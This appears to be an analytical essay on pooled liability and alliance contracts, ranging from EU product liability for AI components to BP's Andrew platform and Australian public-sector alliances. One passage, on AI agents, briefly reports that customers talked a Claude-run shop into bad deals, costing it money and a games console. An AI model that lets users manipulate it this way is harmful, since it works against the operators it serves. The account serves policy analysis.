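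Joint liability also limits what a pool can promise its members. If the app company goes bankrupt before it pays, the user can claim the full €200,000 from the model provider, despite the provider's agreed share of 30 per cent. The provider can try to recover €40,000 from the connector firm, but it may not be able to recover the app company's €100,000. Firms joining a pool would have to consider how solvent the other members are, or insure against their failure.

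A pool would make the biggest difference when no component is defective. Article 14 gives recourse only against other firms that are themselves liable, and a component maker is not liable if its component was sound. It also has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Suppose the connector's documentation had stated plainly that doses arrive without units, and the model had followed the app's instructions. Only the app would then be defective, and the app company would bear all €200,000 unless its contracts gave it another claim. With a half share in the pool, it would bear €100,000.

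The app company deals with the patient and is almost certain to pay for a serious injury, so its *p* in the earlier formula is close to 1. A half share in a pool would roughly halve its incentive to add a dose check. For injuries that the Directive covers, a pool might make suppliers with low caps or good defences more careful, but make the company that deals with the public less careful.

### Giving up the right to recourse

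In a shared-risk contract with a no-blame clause, firms would largely give up recourse against each other. Article 12(2) of the Directive expressly provides for this in one situation. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product has no right of recourse against that firm if it waived the right by contract and the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Partner and linked companies count towards the size limit, so a small subsidiary of a large company may not qualify. According to the recitals, the rule is meant to support innovation in software, and firms in some member states already make such agreements.

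The law is less clear on whether larger firms can waive recourse. The European Parliament and Council of the EU left recourse to national law, and Article 15 protects only the injured person, which suggests that larger firms can also waive it if national law allows. But a firm that regretted its waiver could argue that the special rule for small enterprises would be pointless if every firm could waive recourse. An app company and a major model provider would therefore need to check whether a no-blame clause between them is valid in each country where someone might enforce it.

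### Whether the rules fit AI agents

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act rests on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can assign responsibility to distinct roles. One of its examples is a small shop that Anthropic let its Claude model run. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. It handled some tasks competently and failed unpredictably at others, and customers could talk it into bad deals. A single test before launch might not have revealed all this. The article also argues that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve the problem of many hands.

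Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on one party, because that party would then be responsible for things it didn't know about or control. They would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but share out duties according to what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer in principle than fixed shares, but someone would have to establish those facts after each failure, which is the expensive part of the present system.

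The Commission says the AI Act already covers agents. Its Service Desk acknowledges that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model broad enough to include them. The same rules therefore apply to agents, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

That deals with whether the Act applies to agents, but the critics mainly complain that its duties will not work well for agents. The 2026 amendments partly address this, since a new provider can now ask for information about known failure modes and for access for testing. But a supplier still cannot disclose a fault that appears only when its component is combined with someone else's.

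The criticism applies less to the Product Liability Directive, because liability under it does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the failure. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Directive's weakness is that it covers only a narrow range of losses.

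### A contrast with the United States

In the United States, liability for defective products is mostly a matter of state law, and states differ on whether a victim can claim the whole loss from one defendant. Individual lawsuits are testing how far responsibility extends to AI suppliers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, including *Mobley v. Workday*. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim in that case that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. If the claim succeeds, the supplier would be directly liable for discrimination, a harm that the European directive leaves out.

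In the other, much newer case, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The suit is about the model provider's own conduct, so it may do little to settle how a provider and its customers should divide a loss.

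## BP's Andrew oil platform and how an alliance contract works

BP's Andrew oil platform in the North Sea made alliancing known. BP discovered the Andrew field in 1974, under 116 metres of water, and for almost twenty years could not find a way to develop it at a profit. In 1993 it brought together seven contractors who agreed to share any savings or overspending on the project. The platform produced its first oil on 26 June 1996, about six months early, and cost £83 million less than the agreed target. The UK government's *Alliancing Best Practice* lists Andrew as the country's first notable alliance for a capital project, but adds that alliances remained a small part of British construction for many years afterwards.

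### Why BP tried it

By 1990 BP's large North Sea fields were starting to decline, and Andrew looked too expensive to replace them. BP had estimated that developing it in the usual way would cost £450 million. Knott (1996), in *BP sharpening focus on improved shareholder value, efficiency*, interviewed the project's deputy manager, Paul Bibby, who blamed part of the expense on the contracts. BP wanted to keep costs down, while its contractors earned more by working more hours. BP also hid its cost estimates from them.

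This time BP gave contractors ten conditions the project had to meet, without a detailed specification, and asked for ideas. The engineering company Brown & Root proposed sharing the risk and the reward. BP then hired Brown & Root to design the platform without a commercial evaluation of its offer, according to *Alliance changes economics of Andrew Field development* (Bakshi, 1995). Bakshi was the Brown & Root manager who devised the sharing formula, so this is an insider's account. BP and Brown & Root chose the other firms together, taking price into account. The drilling company Santa Fe hesitated because it would have to share losses without controlling the final cost.

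All seven contractors had joined by October 1993. Within two months they and BP agreed a target cost of £373 million, at which each contractor would make its normal profit. BP's board approved the project in February 1994. The last column of the table applies the agreed shares to the £83 million that the project eventually saved.

| Party | Work | Share of gains and losses | Share of the saving |
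|---|---|---|---|
| BP and the field's other owners | Client | 46% | £38.2m |
| Brown & Root | Design and project management | 22% | £18.3m |
| Trafalgar House | Building the deck | 12% | £10.0m |
| Highlands Fabricators | Building the jacket, the steel frame that stands on the seabed | 6% | £5.0m |
| Saipem | Installing the platform at sea | 6% | £5.0m |
| Allseas | Pipelines | 4% | £3.3m |
| Santa Fe | Drilling | 3% | £2.5m |
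| Emtunga | Living quarters | 1% | £0.8m |

Bibby told Knott that the firms with the most influence over the result were supposed to have the largest shares. Brown & Root, which had proposed the formula, owned Highlands Fabricators, so its group held 28 per cent.

*Collective effort drives down cost of shelved Andrew development* (Backman, 1996) reports that the contractors would pay at most £27 million towards an overrun. They bore 54 per cent of any overrun up to that cap, so they would have reached it when the project was £50 million over target. If the project had cost £450 million, as BP originally estimated, the contractors would have lost £27 million and the field's owners £50 million.

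The alliance had its first test before construction began. In January 1994 the oil price fell from $18 to $12 a barrel, and BP asked the contractors to help it spend less in 1994 and 1995. Highlands Fabricators delayed its start on the jacket from May to December 1994, which deferred £10 million of spending. Under an ordinary contract, a client that asks for a seven-month delay can expect a claim for compensation. Brown & Root also redesigned the jacket to stand on 12 piles instead of 16, which saved £1.8 million.

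### What the platform cost

The platform cost £290 million against a target of £373 million. Reports in the trade press agree on both figures, although Backman rounds the saving down to £80 million. All the figures come from BP or its contractors, and one is misleading. Bakshi describes the drop from £450 million to £373 million as a 21 per cent reduction, but it is 17 per cent. The higher figure divides the saving by the new cost instead of the old one.

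The owners had to pay the contractors 54 per cent of the saving, about £45 million. Assuming the £290 million cost of the platform leaves out that bonus, the owners paid about £335 million in all.

The largest single saving that BP described came from the hook-up, the work of connecting everything once the platform is at sea. Decks usually left the yard about 97 per cent complete. Trafalgar House finished Andrew's deck onshore, and the hook-up took seven days and cost £20 million less than the £27 million budget. The jacket cost £24.2 million against a budget of £33 million. BP changed the design significantly, but no contractor had claimed extra money for the changes by the time the platform began producing oil.

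### What one success can prove

The contractors helped to choose the target from which BP calculated their bonus. Each unnecessary £1 million in the target would earn them £540,000 without any real saving. BP had a reason to resist a padded target, since its board would not approve an unprofitable project, and people on both sides remembered the £373 million target as hard to accept. But by January 1995, when Bakshi published the account of the project, the team was already working to an internal target of £320 million, though work on the jacket had begun only the month before. Bibby later admitted to Knott that the official target now appeared to have been "an easy one after all".

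A contractor can benefit from a late target without padding its figures. Ashcraft, in *Integrated Project Delivery Agreement*, an American lawyer's guide based on more than fifty projects, explains that a firm acting purely in its economic interest will keep its best ideas to itself until the parties have fixed the target. Ideas raised earlier lower the target, so only the owner gains from them. Ashcraft therefore recommends fixing the target before the design is far advanced.

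An owner can also pay an outsider to check that the target isn't padded, though this doesn't protect against a target that is too optimistic. *Project Alliances*, a paper by the Australian construction lawyer Jones, describes such a check on a sewage tunnel in Sydney. An independent expert estimated the range of prices that ordinary bidders would have offered and found the alliance's target slightly too high, so the alliance cut its allowance for surprises. The ground then turned out worse than expected, and there was no saving to share.

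The £450 million is a weak comparison too, because it was only an estimate. Some of the savings also didn't come from the contract. An earlier plan called for 18 conventional wells, and replacing them with ten horizontal ones helped lower the estimate before construction began. Comparisons with earlier work are more convincing. The yard that built the jacket used fewer hours per ton than it had on any previous jacket.

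Andrew is good evidence that eight companies could finish a large and difficult project under an alliance contract without claims against each other. It is weaker evidence that the formula caused the savings, because the contractors also joined much earlier than usual. It proves almost nothing about hidden defects, since Knott and Backman published their reports in July 1996, within days of first oil, before such defects would have had time to appear.

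The alliance also rewarded its members for leaving things out. Jacket legs normally had watertight partitions inside to limit flooding if a leg was damaged. Saipem and the team removed them, saving £700,000. Everyone who approved the change stood to share the saving, though it may have been sound engineering, since it also removed some valves and protected the hydraulic lines by running them inside the legs. Lloyd's, an outside body with no stake in the target, had to certify the platform as fit for use.

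The Britannia platform, which Chevron and Conoco developed a few years later, had a better safeguard. Oil & Gas Journal's *Chevron/Conoco Venture Considers Lessons Of Britannia Development* reports that the contractors for its upper structure would receive 45 per cent of the savings on that structure, but only after a year of full gas sales, and subject to tests of running costs and reliability. A firm that had saved money through poor work could lose its bonus if the equipment broke down.

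### The board and the books

For Andrew, BP kept a conventional works contract with each contractor, which described the job and how BP would pay for it. All eight companies then signed a single alliance agreement covering the board and the shared gains and losses. Later alliances more often put everything into one document.

Each alliance member has a seat on a board that makes the main decisions. At Andrew every company had an equal vote, even though Emtunga's share was 1 per cent and BP's was 46. Jones quotes the agreement for the National Museum of Australia, under which the board's decisions had to be unanimous. Lawyers recommend leaving out any procedure for breaking deadlocks, so that the members have to resolve them themselves. Below the board, a project manager runs a mixed team and gives each job to the most suitable person, whichever firm employs them.

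The members also open their books, because the owner pays each firm its actual costs and has to be able to check them. Billing rates can contain hidden profit. Ashcraft notes that some builders charge a standard rate for a role such as senior estimator and make a profit whenever they assign someone who costs less. Design firms usually include profit in every hour they bill. Before work starts, the parties therefore have to agree which costs the owner will reimburse and remove the profit from the rates.

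An Australian mining case shows what can happen if a firm cheats. Thiess, a contractor, had agreed to work for its costs plus an agreed profit, and the parties shared the risk that costs would change. Its client, Placer, grew suspicious of the cost estimates and made Thiess bid for the remaining work. The estimates were higher than Thiess's own bid and much higher than other contractors' bids. Placer ended the contract, Thiess sued for its lost profits, and Placer argued that Thiess had broken its duty of good faith by hiding profit in the estimates. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Western Australia found for Placer. Jones doubts that every client could win such a case, because a client that examined its partners closely before signing may find it hard to say that it relied on their figures.

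### Payment in three parts

The owner pays each firm's direct costs, such as wages and materials, whatever the project ends up costing. It also owes each firm a fee, which covers profit and sometimes overheads. The gain or pain adjusts this fee at the end of the project.

The fee is a fixed sum, so a firm can't increase it by doing more work and loses nothing by passing work to another firm. In one of Ashcraft's examples, the electricians, plumbers and ventilation engineers on a building all need brackets in the ceiling. If each firm's profit depended on its own volume of work, each would insist on installing its own brackets. With fixed fees, one firm can install them all.

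Direct costs include the cost of mistakes. If a designer's error forces a builder to do a job twice, the owner pays for both attempts. Jones points out that this holds even when the error was negligent, and that a firm normally risks no more than its profit. In return, the owner avoids paying for the reserve that each firm would add to a fixed price in case something went wrong.

### The no-blame clause

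The members promise not to sue each other except for wilful default. The National Museum agreement defined wilful default as a reckless or wanton act that shows utter disregard for its harmful and avoidable consequences, or a failure to pay money within 30 days of a demand. It excluded "any error of judgment, mistake, act or omission, whether negligent or not", if the firm had acted in good faith.

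An engineer who miscalculates a load has not committed wilful default, even if no competent engineer would have made the mistake, but a firm that knowingly covers up a cracked beam very likely has. The clause binds the owner as well as the other firms, but Jones observes that the owner gives up more, because the other firms do most of the work and so make most of the mistakes. The owner may not be able to claim on the designer's insurance either, since ordinary liability policies pay only when the designer is liable.

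Most subcontractors work under ordinary contracts and are not part of the promise. Sometimes the alliance gives important subcontractors a smaller alliance of their own. On Britannia, a couple of these smaller alliances ran into trouble, and the members had to change the contracts to get the work finished. The firms in them knew less about how the incentives were supposed to work.

### How American contracts differ

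Integrated project delivery grew out of alliancing and uses much the same payment formula, but it usually waives less liability. O'Connor compared the early standard contracts in *Integrated Project Delivery* (2009). He was the lawyer for the group that drafted one of them, the American Institute of Architects (AIA) C195 family. Under C195, the members set up a company to carry out the project.

| Contract | If the members disagree about a decision | What they can still claim from each other |
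|---|---|---|
| Alliance | They have to keep talking | Losses from wilful default |
| ConsensusDOCS 300 | The owner decides | The parties choose: either they release each other from losses caused by joint decisions, or each stays liable for its own conduct, with or without a limit |
| AIA C195 | The owner decides | For the designers and builders, losses up to the insurance the contract requires, with no such limit for wilful misconduct |

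Ashcraft's firm uses a compromise for making decisions. If the project managers can't agree, senior managers decide by majority vote. The owner can overrule them, but the designer or builder can then dispute the owner's order and may get more money or time.

Some American contracts divide liability by date. The parties give up claims that arise before completion, which mostly concern cost and delay, but keep claims for defective work that arise afterwards. This gives a builder a strong reason to find its own defects before completion, while the pool still pays for repairs. After completion, the builder has a reason not to report a defect, because it may have to pay for the whole repair, which it would not have to do under a full no-blame clause.

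### The formula with numbers

In an invented example, the target cost is £100 million, and the owner splits any difference between the target and the final cost equally with three firms. The firms divide their half 50/30/20. They also earn fees totalling £10 million on top of the target, divided in the same proportions and all at risk. If *T* is the target, *C* the final cost and *s* a firm's share of the half, the firm gains *s*(*T* − *C*)/2. When *C* is higher than *T*, this amount is negative and the firm pays it, up to the whole of its fee.

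| Outturn cost | 50% firm | 30% firm | 20% firm | Owner's gain or loss | Owner pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £92m | +£2.0m | +£1.2m | +£0.8m | +£4m | £106m |
| £100m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | £110m |
| £110m | −£2.5m | −£1.5m | −£1.0m | −£5m | £115m |
| £120m | −£5.0m | −£3.0m | −£2.0m | −£10m | £120m |
| £130m | −£5.0m | −£3.0m | −£2.0m | −£20m | £130m |

At £130 million, the firms' half of the £30 million overrun would be £15 million, but they have only £10 million of fees to lose, so the owner bears the other £20 million. The firms reach this limit at £120 million. Further overruns cost them nothing under the contract, because they have no profit left to lose and the owner still pays for their wages and materials. The formula therefore stops rewarding care when a project is in serious trouble, which may be when care matters most.

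### The free-rider objection

Suppose the 20 per cent firm makes a mistake that adds £5 million to the cost. The owner pays £2.5 million and the three firms share the other £2.5 million. The firm that made the mistake pays a fifth of the firms' share, or £0.5 million. If it had to pay the full £5 million itself, it would have ten times as much financial reason to avoid the mistake.

Economists call this free riding, and the standard analysis is Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In the model, each member of a team decides how much effort to make, and only the team's joint result is observable. A member bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only a share of what the effort produces. To give every member the right incentive, the team would have to pay each of them the whole of every extra pound it earns. It has only one pound to divide, so no way of sharing out the full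 result can solve the problem.

Holmstrom's solution is a principal who can pay the team less than it produces. In the example, the owner might keep all £10 million of fees if the project went over its target by any amount. A mistake that caused an overrun would then cost the 20 per cent firm its £2 million fee, instead of £0.5 million. But the owner would profit from a small overrun. If the project cost £101 million, the owner would pay £1 million more and save £10 million in fees, so the firms would have to trust the owner not to cause an overrun. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that this kind of penalty does not generally produce the best level of effort when the team's members dislike risk.

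Unlike the model, an alliance reimburses direct costs. Suppose a £1 million inspection would prevent the £5 million mistake. The inspection is a project cost, so the 20 per cent firm pays only £0.1 million of it and avoids a loss of £0.5 million. Because the formula reduces the firm's cost and benefit in the same proportion, the firm should want the inspection whenever the project as a whole would gain from it. In the earlier example of the missing time zone, the connector firm had to pay for its own testing. If the pool had covered the test as well as the loss, a quarter share would have been enough to make testing worthwhile.

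This leaves the kinds of care that a firm can't bill for. To prevent the mistake, a firm might have to take its best engineer off another client's job and lose £1 million of profit. It would bear that whole loss but save only £0.5 million, so it sends someone else.

### Replies to the objection

The owner and the other two firms bear £4.5 million of the loss between them, which gives them good reason to monitor the 20 per cent firm, and the open books and mixed teams let them do so. At Andrew, Santa Fe had members of its drilling crew review the design of the rig they would be using. But mutual monitoring replaced some of the ordinary supervision. BP put only 14 of its own people on the project and none of them permanently at the jacket yard, and the alliance kept inspection of its suppliers' work to a minimum.

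It also matters whether the members' efforts support or replace each other. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), a theoretical paper, points out that when one member works harder, colleagues whose work complements that effort have more reason to work hard too, while those whose work can substitute for it are tempted to relax. On a platform, accurate drawings make careful cutting more worthwhile, but two firms that check the same weld may each leave it to the other. Ashcraft, who strongly favours shared-risk contracts, warns that badly organised teams suffer from this kind of loafing and can do worse than people working separately.

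Measuring more than the total cost can help separate good work from bad. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, showed that a team can usually divide its full result among its members and still give each the right incentives if it measures enough separate outcomes. The number of outcomes must exceed the total number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Three firms with one choice each would need two measures, and with four choices each they would need seven. Many alliances measure things besides cost, such as delay and quality of work, but real firms make far more than four choices each.

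Involving contractors early prevents some mistakes without relying on incentives. Highlands Fabricators told Andrew's designers which versions of the jacket would be cheapest to build. Trafalgar House fed Brown & Root's electronic drawings into its cutting machines, so nobody had to redraw them and risk new errors.

Hope of future work gives a firm another reason to take care, even when its current contract gives it little. Two of Andrew's contractors, Brown & Root and the jacket yard, went on to join the alliance for BP's next big North Sea project, the Eastern Trough Area Project. According to *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), a team that works together repeatedly can sometimes reach full efficiency without an outsider to impose penalties, depending on what kind of private information its members have. This incentive is weaker for a firm that doesn't expect to work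 with its partners again, and a project alliance lasts for only one project.

The last reply is that making firms pay for their own mistakes also fails when nobody can trace them. The free-rider model assumes that only the joint result is visible, so a court could not tell who had caused the loss either. The 20 per cent firm pays a tenth of the loss in the pool. By the earlier comparison with two-party contracts, the pool therefore gives it more reason to be careful only if the chance of a successful claim against it is below one in ten. That chance is probably much higher for a bad weld with the welder's number beside it, so the objection holds in that case, but it could easily be lower for a fault that comes from the way several firms' work fits together.

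Evidence from real projects is limited but mildly encouraging. *Reducing opportunistic behaviour through a project alliance* (2011) followed a complex project whose parties switched from an ordinary design-and-build contract to an alliance at the end of their negotiations, and found less opportunistic behaviour under the alliance's incentives. However, this was only one project, and its parties had chosen to switch.

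### Whether the contract is necessary

Some people in the industry support collaboration but see no need for a multiparty contract. Post (2010) interviewed several of them, mostly engineers and builders, for *Integrated-Project-Delivery Boosters Ignore Many Flashing Red Lights*. Robert Hazleton of the steel contractor Herrick said firms could collaborate without taking responsibility for other people's mistakes. Jon Magnusson, a structural engineer, thought good firms already worked this way. Derek Cunz of Mortenson Construction recommended keeping the traditional contracts and adding an umbrella agreement about teamwork and incentives. BP used a similar two-layer arrangement at Andrew, but its umbrella agreement also made the firms share losses.

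Lawyers' doubts have mostly been about the no-blame clause. Jones cites two lawyers, Misko and Fielding, who saw no reason why a contractor working for a share of the gains should escape liability for risks clearly within its control. Jones thinks keeping that liability may be prudent, because the threat of losing some profit may not be enough to ensure good work. Ashcraft disagrees, arguing that fear of liability leads people to withhold information. But Ashcraft accepts that separate, interlocking contracts could serve the same purpose, and prefers a single agreement mainly because it is simpler and less likely to contradict itself.

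*How do contract types and incentives matter to project performance?* (Suprapto, Bakker and colleagues, 2015) found no direct difference in performance between contract types, or between projects with and without financial incentives. Alliances and incentive contracts tended to go with better attitudes and teamwork, which in turn went with better results. This partly supports the sceptics, since a team that already works well may gain little from a new contract, but it also suggests that the contract can help a team that isn't working well.

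BP later tried the sceptics' approach at the Clair field, west of Shetland. According to the National Audit Office's *Case studies*, it used a target cost and the working habits it had learned at Andrew, but no alliance. It aimed to build the platform for about £200 million; earlier attempts had got no lower than £300 million. The team also borrowed simpler designs from the Gulf of Mexico, so Clair doesn't show how much the contract matters.

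## Australia's public-sector alliances

BP's Andrew platform was a single project, but Australian governments have since signed enough alliance contracts for researchers to examine dozens at once. Australia's first alliance, for the Wandoo oil project, dates from 1994, and public agencies later used alliances to build roads, railways and water systems. From 2004 to 2009, alliances in those three sectors were worth A$32 billion across New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia. Private companies had pioneered the method but hardly increased their use of it in those years.

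The four states' treasuries wanted to know whether alliances were good value. Victorian officials visited about 40 agencies, contractors, designers, law firms and advisers, and the agencies offered no hard evidence that alliances served the public better than other contracts. One adviser, whose job was to help alliances work, had never advised a client against using one. The treasuries commissioned a study from the consulting firm Evans & Peck and the University of Melbourne. Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance published it as *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (2009).

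### How the researchers chose their cases

The researchers approached the leaders of 71 government alliances, each worth more than A$100 million. They received 82 replies covering 46 alliances, then studied 14 of the 46 in detail through interviews and project documents. Nine of the 14 were in Queensland. The researchers promised confidentiality, so readers can't match the figures to named projects.

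Some of Evans & Peck's team had advised the owner, the contractors or the alliance itself on projects in the study, and the firm added several internal reviews of the findings to guard against bias. The industry body, the Alliancing Association of Australasia, supplied the list of projects and commented on the brief. A project could become a case study only if its staff and records were available and either its owner had nominated it or its members had volunteered. The researchers deliberately included some projects that had performed badly, but people on seriously troubled projects may have been less willing to talk.

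The treasuries originally asked whether alliances gave better value than other contracts. During the study, the researchers widened the question to how governments could get better value from alliances. They listed the difficulty of comparing alliances with traditional projects as one of the study's limitations.

### On target, and half as much again

A government normally approves a project based on a business case, which sets out the expected costs, risks and benefits. The alliance agrees its target cost later, once the firms have joined and worked on the design. In the 14 cases, the cost rose at both stages and then ended almost exactly at the final target. The last column of the table applies the midpoint of each range to an invented project.

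| Stage | Average change in the 14 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | | A$200m |
| First agreed target | 35–45% above the business case | A$280m |
| Final target | 5–10% above the first target | A$301m |
| Outturn cost | About 0.5% below the final target | A$299.5m |

The alliance in the example can truthfully report a saving of A$1.5 million, even though the project cost one and a half times what the government had approved. Across the 14 cases, the final cost was on average 45–55 per cent higher than the business-case estimate.

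The formula for sharing gains and losses starts from the target, so it excludes the first A$80 million of the increase. The next A$21 million raised the target from A$280 million to A$301 million. If the firms take half of any gain or loss, which was the most common arrangement, they gain A$0.75 million under the higher target, whereas they would have lost A$9.75 million under the original one. An owner generally raises a target only when it adds to the work, and the firms should not have to pay for that. But if part of the increase covers the firms' own underestimates, the owner has taken over a loss that they had agreed to share.

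The researchers were suspicious of how closely actual costs matched the final targets. A construction estimate combines hundreds or thousands of guesses, such as how many days rain will stop work, so they would have expected actual costs to differ from it by up to 10 or 20 per cent. Most of these projects finished within 3 per cent, which the researchers called statistically improbable. The evidence did not settle the cause, but they suspected that alliances had adjusted their targets towards costs they could already see coming, or had lost early savings later in the job. Some may also have spent their savings on extra work, because a large saving would have made the target look too generous.

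The firms in these cases had almost no gains or losses to divide, so the study contains little evidence of how firms behave when a pool is costing them money.

### An unfair comparison, up to a point

The researchers compared the alliances' overrun of 45–55 per cent with figures from earlier studies of other contracts. Traditional contracts had cost about 20 per cent more than the business case estimated. Public–private partnerships, in which a private consortium usually finances a project as well as building it, had cost 5–10 per cent more.

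These figures come from different projects, and the alliances probably had the harder ones. Government guidelines recommended alliances for work with unpredictable risks, tight deadlines or a scope that nobody could define in advance. Their business cases were also less detailed, because an alliance requires much less detail at that stage than a traditional contract does. About 14 per cent of the owners surveyed had chosen an alliance before finishing their business case. If the estimate in a business case is too low, every later figure looks worse by comparison.

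The construction market was also booming, with annual spending on roads, railways and water projects rising from A$12 billion in 2003–04 to A$32 billion in 2008–09. Agencies competed for the same builders, and many builders indicated that they would join only alliances that chose members without comparing prices. An agency that offered a traditional contract might have paid more too, or found nobody to do the work.

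These points explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. They also don't excuse how governments responded to the higher figures. In most of the 14 cases, the first target was more than 25 per cent above the business case, yet the researchers saw little sign that anyone formally reconsidered whether to build, and they described alliances as very forgiving of inadequate business cases. A government can use an alliance to start work before it knows what it is buying, which is useful in an emergency but expensive in other circumstances.

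### When participants set their own target

As at Andrew, the firms gained from a higher target cost and the owner from a lower one. Yet they usually set it as one team, and some owners seem to have believed that the alliance's rules on good faith and collective decisions already applied. Occasionally the same lawyer advised both sides on the contract.

The firms had several advantages in negotiating the target cost. They filled most of the jobs that shaped the estimate, and their negotiators negotiated such deals for a living, unlike most public officials. In about half or fewer of the 14 cases, construction started before the parties agreed on the target. An owner can in theory walk away from a bad offer, but once construction had started, it would lose the time it had gained by starting early.

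An independent estimator was meant to protect the owner by checking the target cost. This worked on the Sydney sewage tunnel, but an account published by Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance described weaknesses in the general practice. The alliance's members often chose the estimator together, and the estimator reported to all of them. The fee was usually small, and some estimators checked only the rates for labour and materials, not whether the work was necessary, so a target could include fair prices for a bridge that was wider than needed.

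The researchers wanted owners to hire their own adviser to review the design and prepare a separate cost estimate. They also reported that hard bargaining had occasionally cut a target cost substantially without reducing the firms' profit margins or what the government got, so at least some first offers were higher than they needed to be.

Two of the 14 owners used price competition. Each paid two teams to prepare rival targets, then chose between them on quality as well as price. The researchers couldn't compare the whole cost of a railway with that of a water plant, so they compared four items that every project has: site overheads, design, profit and the cost of preparing the target. Their combined cost was lower under price competition, by 10–12 per cent of the target. Because they had only two such cases, the researchers reduced the figure to 5–10 per cent. Another pair of projects could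 easily have produced a different result.

Victoria's own guide had recommended choosing firms without price competition, and most other states' guides were similar. Supporters argued that competition would damage trust or tempt rival teams to play down risks. The researchers found no sign of either in the two cases, although the owners said that running a competition took a lot of their managers' time. Preparing two targets cost less than preparing one usually did, perhaps because the teams had a fixed deadline and a limit on what they could charge.

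### What the owners got for the money

None of the 14 alliances had a dispute between the owner and the firms that required outside resolution. This is the strongest finding in the contract's favour, though the contract terms partly explain it. Most had an unconditional no-blame clause, and few provided any way to settle a disagreement beyond the alliance's own board. The members had therefore given up most of their means of pursuing a dispute, and they had little to disagree about because costs were so close to target.

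The owners of all 14 projects also said that the participants worked well together, which a no-blame clause can't guarantee. The researchers did not estimate how much money the lack of disputes saved, so it is unknown whether those savings made up for generous targets. They warned that some of the contracts' more aspirational language might not hold up if a project got into serious trouble.

Alliances could often start building many months earlier than under a traditional contract, because design, planning approvals and preparation went on at the same time. Most projects met the completion date in the business case. The researchers repeatedly saw alliances deal with unexpected problems and large changes of plan. They judged from experience, without measuring it, that alliances did this far better than firms under traditional contracts normally would.

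They were less comfortable with how much the firms could decide. Suppose a business case requires a road project to keep rush-hour delays below 15 minutes, and the alliance finds a way to cut them to two. If this costs extra, only the government can say whether the improvement is worth paying for, even if the alliance's members consider it a triumph. But on an alliance board, the firms that earn money from the work help make such decisions. New South Wales's anti-corruption commission had warned in 2006 that a public agency could come to depend on its private partners for information and advice, and lose sight of the public interest. Adding public employees did not seem to solve the problem. The researchers found no clear link between the number of staff an owner had in an alliance and the value it got, although active senior people did give the team clearer direction.

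### Outstanding, according to the participants

Most of the contracts required the members to achieve "outstanding" or "game-breaking" results. The target cost often included money for this, such as for coaches to build a "high performance team". Coaching and related support typically made up 0.25 to 1 per cent of the target cost.

The survey's respondents generally rated their own alliances highly. Across 11 areas, from cost to relations with the public, 15 per cent of the owners' ratings and 22 per cent of the firms' were "game-breaking". The firms were more enthusiastic than the owners, especially about timing, where 72 per cent of firms and 46 per cent of owners thought their alliance had exceeded requirements. Nearly all the owners (97 per cent) said that another kind of contract could not have produced a better result.

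The researchers found outstanding results in at most two of the 14 case studies. Their demanding definition of "outstanding" included a "paradigm shift" and performance that nobody knew was achievable. The respondents may have meant only that the job had gone very well, so the two groups did not necessarily disagree about the facts. Still, the owners had paid for better than ordinary results, and the researchers saw performance much like the industry's usual standard.

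The study offers very little evidence on whether pooled liability brings defects to light. Sixty-three per cent of owners thought the quality of their alliance's work had exceeded requirements, and 3 per cent thought it had fallen short. These are opinions, some about projects still under construction. The researchers published no count of defects or rework.

### The later surveys

In 2008, 2010 and 2012, a group led from RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed recently completed alliances. Walker, Harley and Mills combined the results in a report, *Longitudinal Study of Performance in Large Australasian Public Sector Infrastructure Alliances 2008-2013* (2013), and an article, *Performance of Project Alliancing in Australasia* (2015). The report covers 60 alliances and the article covers 61, two of them in New Zealand. Both use the same three surveys, so the article does not independently confirm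 the report.

The information came mainly from telephone interviews with the people who had run the alliances. The Alliancing Association supplied most of the contacts and some of the funding. Walker and colleagues describe the results as indicative, not conclusive.

On average, the alliances finished 4 per cent below their final targets. The best was 34 per cent below and the worst 31 per cent above, a much wider spread than in the 14 case studies, so some of these firms probably did have serious gains or losses to share. Only about ten of the 60 exceeded the final target, but Walker and colleagues found that 22 of the 50 with figures had exceeded the first agreed target, so the final targets alone make overruns look rare.

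The managers' reasons for exceeding the first target included extra work, slow approvals, high prices during the boom and an underestimate of the design effort. Painshare is supposed to make firms pay for mistakes like that underestimate, but whether they did would depend on whether the owner had raised the target.

Walker and colleagues saw no evidence that the targets were too generous, because the alliances had prepared their budgets by the usual procedures. The 2009 criticism was about those procedures, so this reasoning does not address it.

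### How governments responded

In *STOP PRESS*, a short note for a legal readership, Jones (2009) pointed out that the 2009 researchers recommended keeping alliances despite the cost figures. They would have reserved the method for complex projects whose main risks nobody could measure at the start. They also wanted governments to write better business cases, use a standard contract, and consider price when choosing firms unless there was a compelling reason not to. The researchers judged that the recommendations together could reduce the final cost by 5–15 per cent.

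Federal and state governments changed their policies, and by 2015 Walker and colleagues attributed a fall in the number of alliances to these changes. Their earlier report also mentioned a general decline in infrastructure construction, so the fall did not only reflect governments' views of the contract. Alliances still accounted for billions of dollars of work.

### Paradise Dam

Surveys of recently finished projects can't detect faults that come to light years later. Paradise Dam, near Bundaberg in Queensland, was one of the 71 alliances that the treasuries' researchers approached. The alliance received its permit to build the 53-metre dam in October 2003. In 2015, tests on samples drilled from the dam raised doubts about its strength, and a commission of inquiry later investigated.

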